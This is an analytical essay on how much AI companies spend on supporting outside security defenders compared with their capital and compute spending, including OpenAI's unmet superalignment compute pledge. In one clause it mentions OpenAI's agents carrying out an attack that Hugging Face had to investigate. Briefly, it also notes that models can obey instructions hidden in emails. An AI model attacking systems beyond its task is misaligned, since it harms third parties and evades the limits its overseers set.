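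The price a company pays for a start-up goes to the start-up's previous owners, so it is not part of a research budget. It covers customers, patents, software and expected profits as well as the researchers' skills. If a company buys a start-up for $500 million and then spends $10 million a year on its 20 researchers, the research budget is $10 million a year. If the start-up was already spending that much, the purchase has added nothing to total research spending. The buyer could even reduce that total by moving the researchers to product work.

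## How the money compares with spending on capabilities

Companies disclose little of what they spend on in-house security work, but they usually state the amount when they announce support for outsiders. The table below leaves out bug bounties, which have no fixed budget, and offers such as Thinking Machines Lab's, which set a maximum for each researcher but no total.

| Company and programme | Date | Amount | Cash or credits | Period | What it mainly protects |
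|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Cybersecurity Grant Program | 2023 | $1 million | Both | Not stated | Other software, and some AI systems |
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists, AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | More than $10 million | Cash | Not stated | AI safety, with some studies of cyber risk |
| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, AI Cyber Challenge | 2023–25 | $350,000 each | Credits | The competition | Other software |
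| Amazon, Nova AI Challenge | Final in June 2025 | $3.2 million, plus cloud credits | Both | The competition | AI systems |
| Anthropic, Python Software Foundation | 2026 | $1.5 million | Cash | Two years | Other software |
| OpenAI, expanded grant program | February 2026 | $10 million | Credits | Not stated | Other software |
| Five corporate groups, Linux Foundation grants | March 2026 | $12.5 million | Cash | Not stated | Other software |
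| GitHub, open-source support | 2026 | $5.5 million | Both | Not stated | Other software |
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | April 2026 | Up to $100 million | Credits | Not stated | Other software |
| Anthropic, open-source donations | April 2026 | $4 million | Cash | Paid by August 2026 | Other software |
| Anthropic, US state and local governments | June 2026 | Up to $15 million | Credits | Not stated | Other software |
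| Google DeepMind and partners, multi-agent research | June 2026 | Up to $10 million | Cash | One or two years | AI safety; security share unknown |
| Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund | August 2026 | $35 million | Credits | Not stated | Other software |
| OpenAI, US water systems | By September 2026 | Up to $1 million | Credits | Not stated | Other software |
| OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | September 2026 | $1 billion | Subsidised access, perhaps with training and support | Six months | Other software |
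| OpenAI, AWS customers | December 2026 | Up to $25 million | Credits | To March 31, 2027 | Other software |

The 2026 commitments add up to at most $1.18 billion. That excludes the multi-agent call and the December credits, which may be part of OpenAI's $1 billion Daybreak commitment. Daybreak makes up about 85% of the total, and about 98% of it is credits or subsidised access. Hardly any of the total is for protecting AI systems. The largest sum in the table that is clearly for that purpose is Amazon's $3.2 million.

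### What the companies spend

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spend the most on data centres and chips. The forecasts below are the companies' own, which Fitzgerald (2026) collected in *Follow the CAPEX* after their third-quarter results. The nine-month figures come from a Turkish article on the same results, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*.

| Company | Capital expenditure, January–September 2026 | Forecast for 2026 |
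|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $175.7 billion | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $132 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $106 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $83.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $496.7 billion | $720–740 billion |

EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range for the year. Analysts disagree more about the money already spent. Fitzgerald's nine-month total is above $515 billion, partly because he counts equipment Amazon acquires through finance leases. For the third quarter alone, his figure is more than $210 billion, while the Financial Times' is $207 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The two nine-month totals differ by about $18 billion, or 15 times the year's defensive commitments.

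OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so those costs appear as operating expenses. Anthropic's are easier to check because the company is going public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26 and added third-quarter figures in an amended version a week later. OpenAI's figures come from press reports on what it told investors.

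| Company | Measure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic | Revenue, third quarter | $17.0 billion | Amended company filing |
| Anthropic | Computing and infrastructure, first half | $8.95 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic | Computing and infrastructure, third quarter | $9.86 billion | Analyst's summary of company figures |
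| Anthropic | Research and development, first half | $9.74 billion | Trade press |
| OpenAI | Revenue, third quarter | About $10 billion | Press reports of investor documents |
| OpenAI | Adjusted operating loss, third quarter | $10.9 billion | Press reports of investor documents |
| OpenAI | Computing, 2026 | About $50 billion | Company commitment, reported by Epoch AI |

Quarterly and half-year accounts are normally unaudited, even in a stock-market filing, so all the 2026 figures in both tables are best read as statements by the companies or reports about them. The third-quarter computing figure comes from Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies. The research figure is the most weakly supported of Anthropic's numbers, because it comes from a chart caption in R&D World.

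PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) and Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) relay other outlets' reports on OpenAI. OpenAI's adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion in share-based pay, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report that 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) summarises in Chinese.

Run rates are even less reliable. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI gave a run rate of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives only $40 billion.

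### Matching company and period

A fair comparison uses the same company and, as far as possible, the same months. Mixing periods can easily produce an alarming ratio. For example, Anthropic has agreed to about $895.4 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Its $150 million in credits for defenders is less than 0.02% of that, but the agreements run for many years, some depend on conditions, and Anthropic will presumably offer more credits in that time.

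Amazon's contribution to the Linux Foundation grants is the easiest to compare, because AWS stated the amount and the money is cash. The $2.5 million equals about $1 for every $88,000 of Amazon's forecast capital spending for 2026.

Microsoft's bug bounties are about twice as large as a share of its research spending as they are as a share of its capital spending. Microsoft paid researchers $17 million in bounties in the year to June 2025. Its audited annual report for that year lists $64.6 billion in purchases of property and equipment, excluding finance leases, and $32.5 billion in research and development. The bounties equal 0.026% of the first figure and 0.052% of the second. Both the bounties and the spending cover Windows, games and everything else Microsoft makes, so the comparison is weak evidence about AI in particular.

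For OpenAI, the $1 billion should be compared with six months of spending. At the third quarter's pace, six months of revenue would be $20 billion. Adding the adjusted loss to revenue gives adjusted operating costs of $20.9 billion a quarter, or $41.8 billion over six months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports a computing commitment of $50 billion for the year, half of which is $25 billion. OpenAI's research budget isn't public.

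Anthropic's most detailed accounts cover the first half of 2026. In those months the company promised up to $115 million in credits and, assuming it paid a fifth of the Linux Foundation grants, at most about $8 million in cash. It could take until well after June to fulfil these promises, so counting them all in one half-year favours Anthropic.

Credits also have to be valued at what they cost the company to provide. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.38 billion in that half-year, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. R&D World cites a similar estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which puts the gross margin on running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model above 85%. OpenAI's cost is unknown. The last column below assumes that each dollar of credit costs Anthropic 15 cents and OpenAI 30 cents, and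 that recipients use all their credits.

| Commitment | Compared with | Credits at list price | Credits at assumed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, $1 billion over six months | Revenue, $20 billion | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| | Computing, $25 billion | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| | Adjusted operating costs, $41.8 billion | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Anthropic, $123 million in the first half of 2026 | Computing and infrastructure, $8.95 billion | 1.4% | 0.3% |
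| | Research and development, $9.74 billion | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| | Computing for training, research and internal use, at least $5.93 billion | 2.1% | 0.4% |

The result depends more on how credits are valued than on which denominator is used. Valuing credits at their assumed cost instead of list price cuts OpenAI's ratio by 70%, while using the smallest denominator instead of the largest roughly doubles it. If recipients used only two-fifths of OpenAI's $1 billion, the commitment would cost $120 million at 30 cents per dollar, or about 0.5% of six months' spending on computing.

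There is also a reason to value the credits above the cost of serving them. Anthropic says in its filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Credits used in those conditions displace paid use, so each dollar of credit costs Anthropic close to a dollar in lost revenue.

List price can also overstate what credits are worth because some recipients would never have paid it. OpenAI offers verified government bodies its Daybreak Blue models at half the standard price, so a town that receives $50,000 in credits for those models could have bought the same usage for $25,000.

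Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's free service for the general public cost at most $640 million in the first half of 2026. By comparison, serving all $115 million of the defenders' credits would cost about $17 million if each dollar of credit costs 15 cents to serve.

### Why capex overstates capabilities research

Much of the capex in these comparisons pays for things other than making AI more capable. By Fitzgerald's figures, about 35% of Amazon's third-quarter capex was outside its cloud business. The cloud business rents computers to banks, retailers and video services as well as AI companies. Most of the computing power in AI chips probably does not belong to the companies developing the most advanced models, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Other users need the chips to recommend videos, place advertisements and run existing models.

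Capex also records a purchase all at once, though the equipment lasts for years. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, nearly all of it on technical infrastructure. About 65% of the infrastructure money went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and 40. Suppose the data centres last 20 years on average. Spread over its useful life, the quarter's spending comes to

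*$33.4 billion ÷ 6 + $18.0 billion ÷ 20 ≈ $6.5 billion a year*

A grant, by contrast, is usually spent within a year or two. Comparing it with the full $51.4 billion for equipment makes defence spending look about eight times smaller than comparing it with the equipment's annual cost.

Adding the companies' spending together can also count the same chips twice. Anthropic rents chips from Amazon and Google, so those chips can appear in both Amazon's capex and Anthropic's computing costs.

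But capex leaves out researchers' salaries and some of the capacity that companies rent. Fitzgerald describes data centres in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Meta will own a fifth of them and lease them once they are ready, so much of the cost may never appear in its capex.

Research and development spending is a better measure for companies that report it, but it also includes research on safety and security. Anthropic's computing bill for "training, research and internal use" presumably covers its defensive scans of open-source software, so the ratios for Anthropic compare its support for outsiders with a budget that already includes some defensive work.

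### The missing cost of defence

Staff time is the largest gap in the defensive spending figures. A year's work by Anthropic's 150 reassigned engineers would cost an estimated $30 million. That is more than the company's cash donations and credits from the first half of 2026, which would cost it $25 million if each dollar of credits costs it 15 cents. If a third of the engineers' work goes toward resisting attackers, their salaries alone would add $10 million a year to the company's defensive spending.

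Anthropic postponed training a powerful model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Such a delay can cost more than any grant, but no security budget would record the cost, which includes the sales the model would have brought in.

Some charitable giving may also pay for defensive research. Sacra reports that Anthropic recorded about $2 billion in the third quarter for matching donations. If 1% of that went to groups working on AI security, they would receive more than all the cash Anthropic has announced for open-source projects.

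Because of these gaps, the true ratio for in-house and outside work combined is higher than the ratio in the table, perhaps several times higher. The gaps do not affect the finding that outside support is small and comes mostly as credits.

### Papers, people and computing time

Counting research papers avoids the problem of pricing credits. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues cite an estimate that 1% to 3% of AI publications are on safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, put the share at about 2% for 2017 to 2022. Both figures predate the current generation of models. They also depend on the definition of safety, which only partly overlaps with the security of AI systems.

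Paper counts probably overstate safety's share of the companies' own research. A developer has commercial reasons to keep its best training methods secret, and fewer reasons to hide a defence it wants others to adopt. If it publishes half of its safety work and a tenth of its capabilities work, safety will look five times larger relative to capabilities than it is.

Headcounts are harder to inflate than spending figures. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, so the 150 reassigned engineers were 2.8% of its staff. It already had a security team, so its security workforce is larger than that. Across the field, Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that roughly 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. Such a count would miss many security specialists at AI companies because they think of themselves as ordinary software engineers.

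Computing time would be the most informative measure, because chips are the main limit on what AI companies can do. One of the few published figures is for OpenAI's search for Linux flaws, which used $1.2 million in credits at list price over about 30 hours. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI's computing costs about $171 million per 30 hours, so the search took at most 0.7% of the company's computing while it lasted. If a dollar of credits costs OpenAI 30 cents to provide, the share falls to 0.2%. OpenAI may run many other defensive projects, but if it can calculate the cost of one search, it could publish the total for all of them.

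### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Alignment is safety research, so the promise does not count as security funding, but it is a useful test of how well an AI company keeps its pledges.

Ten months later, in May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that its allocation had never come close to 20%. Leike's statement is stronger evidence than Fortune's more specific claim because he put his name to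 it, though he had just resigned over disagreements with the company's leadership.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded. It applied to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company has grown enormously since. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the growth of OpenAI's computing expenditure at about three times a year. If its computing power had grown at the same rate, the promised amount would have fallen as a share of the total like this:

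*20% → 6.7% after one year → 2.2% after two → 0.7% after three*

By July 2026, OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving alignment less than 1% of its computing power. The actual share may have fallen more slowly or more quickly, because "secured" could include chips that had not yet arrived and spending is only a rough measure of computing power.

Outsiders could not track the pledge's progress because OpenAI did not publish how much the 20% amounted to or when it would be delivered. The Daybreak commitment specifies $1 billion and a target date, but the public still has to rely on OpenAI to say whether it delivered.

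### Public money

Governments fund this work on a similar scale to the companies, if OpenAI's $1 billion is excluded. The UK AI Security Institute obtained an additional £120 million in October 2026. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, that is about $156 million, slightly more than all of Anthropic's credits for defenders at list price. Unlike the credits, this money can pay salaries. Only part of it counts as security funding, because the institute also tests models for dangers unrelated to attackers. Spread over three years, the full £120 million would be about $52 million a year, roughly a quarter of what OpenAI spends in a day, based on the adjusted costs estimated above.

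The US government has a closer equivalent to Daybreak. In 2021 Congress set aside $1 billion over four years for the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, the same amount that OpenAI promised for six months. States had to pass most of the money on to local governments, which could spend it on training, equipment and staff as well as software. OpenAI's commitment is faster and gives defenders tools that did not exist in 2021, but local governments could use the federal grants to pay engineers to fix the flaws those tools find.

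The AI Cyber Challenge offered $29.5 million in publicly funded prizes, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together contributed $1.05 million in credits to the contest.

### The argument that companies underinvest

The case for more spending comes from the economics of security, not from these ratios, and it would apply even to companies whose managers cared a great deal about defence.

Its first premise is that attacks on AI companies harm other people. Hugging Face, for example, had to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. If thieves stole a model's weights and used the model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would suffer much of the damage. Unless courts or regulators make the developer pay for those losses, the developer has little financial reason to count them when it sets its security budget.

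A simple version of a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002 shows the effect. A company chooses its security spending, *z*, to make the following total as small as possible:

*z + p(z) × L*

Here *p(z)* is the probability of a successful attack, which falls as spending *z* rises, and *L* is the loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability is 0.2 ÷ (1 + *z*), with *z* in millions of dollars. If an attack would cost the company $20 million, its best choice is to spend $1 million, which leaves a 10% chance of a successful attack. If the same attack would also cost outsiders $160 million, the best choice for everyone together is $5 million, which cuts the chance to about 3%, but the company's own best choice is still $1 million.

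The second premise is that knowledge about defence spreads. Once the Berkeley group had published StruQ and its code, any developer could use the idea. This is good for the public, but a company that pays for such research gets only a fraction of the benefit. The premise applies most to general methods and least to repairs to a company's own login page, which do little for anyone else.

Third, the research also benefits some of a company's rivals, so each company has a reason to wait for others to pay for it, as with shared software such as PyTorch. That reason is stronger in a close race, because $10 million spent on a shared defence can't go towards the company's next model.

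If these premises hold, companies will spend less on defence than would be best for everyone, and the shortfall will be largest for research that others can use. The funding record fits this prediction. OpenAI put more than 250 people to work on its own services, while five of the world's richest corporate groups together gave $12.5 million for open-source security. The record also fits other explanations. For example, open-source projects may have too few people to make use of more money, as Greg Kroah-Hartman's comment on the Linux Foundation grants suggests.

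The argument supports spending more but doesn't establish how much more. In their 2024 paper, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's research and development spending in the first half of 2026 would be about $3.2 billion, 26 times the $123 million it has committed to outside defenders. That comparison is unfair to Anthropic, because the proposal covers far more than security and would include the company's own safety research. Nobody outside the company can calculate how close it comes to a third.

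### Objections

Capable models also help defenders. Claude Mythos Preview could find the old flaw in OpenBSD because Anthropic had spent heavily on making its models better at programming and reasoning. On this view, part of every capabilities budget also funds defence, so a ratio of capabilities spending to defence spending makes little sense.

This objection is stronger for AI that protects other software than for the security of AI systems themselves. A model that is good at finding memory errors may still obey instructions hidden in an email. Its ability to find those errors also helps attackers, so counting all capabilities spending as defence would ignore the new danger it creates. The net effect depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more, and spending on access for defenders, checks on users and faster repairs can affect that.

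Companies also have commercial reasons to take security seriously. About 250 of Anthropic's customers each paid it at least $10 million over the year to September 2026, for a total of at least $2.5 billion. A serious breach could drive many of them away, and that risk may do more to improve Anthropic's security than any appeal to the public interest. Customers also pay for defence directly when they buy products such as Claude Security and the commercial version of CodeMender.

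However, customers mostly pay to protect themselves. A bank asks whether its own data is safe, but has little reason to pay for a defence that protects strangers from a stolen model. It also struggles to judge what it is buying, because two assistants can look equally secure until somebody attacks them. Commercial pressure therefore only partly weakens the first premise, for harm to paying customers.

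The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows the right ratio of defensive spending to capabilities spending. Defensive research can be very cheap. The Berkeley group needed only four chips to train SecAlign, whereas training a leading model requires a data centre. Defensive research would therefore not need an equal budget to be equally effective. Defence also has other bottlenecks, such as the shortage of people to repair open-source software.

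This is a good reason to reject any fixed share, including one-third, as a measure of whether a company is doing enough. It is better to ask what additional funding would achieve. OpenAI's cybersecurity program and the AI Safety Fund both turned down most of their applicants, and some of the rejected proposals were surely weak. If funders published how many proposals passed review but were rejected only for lack of money, outsiders could estimate how much more good research additional money could fund.
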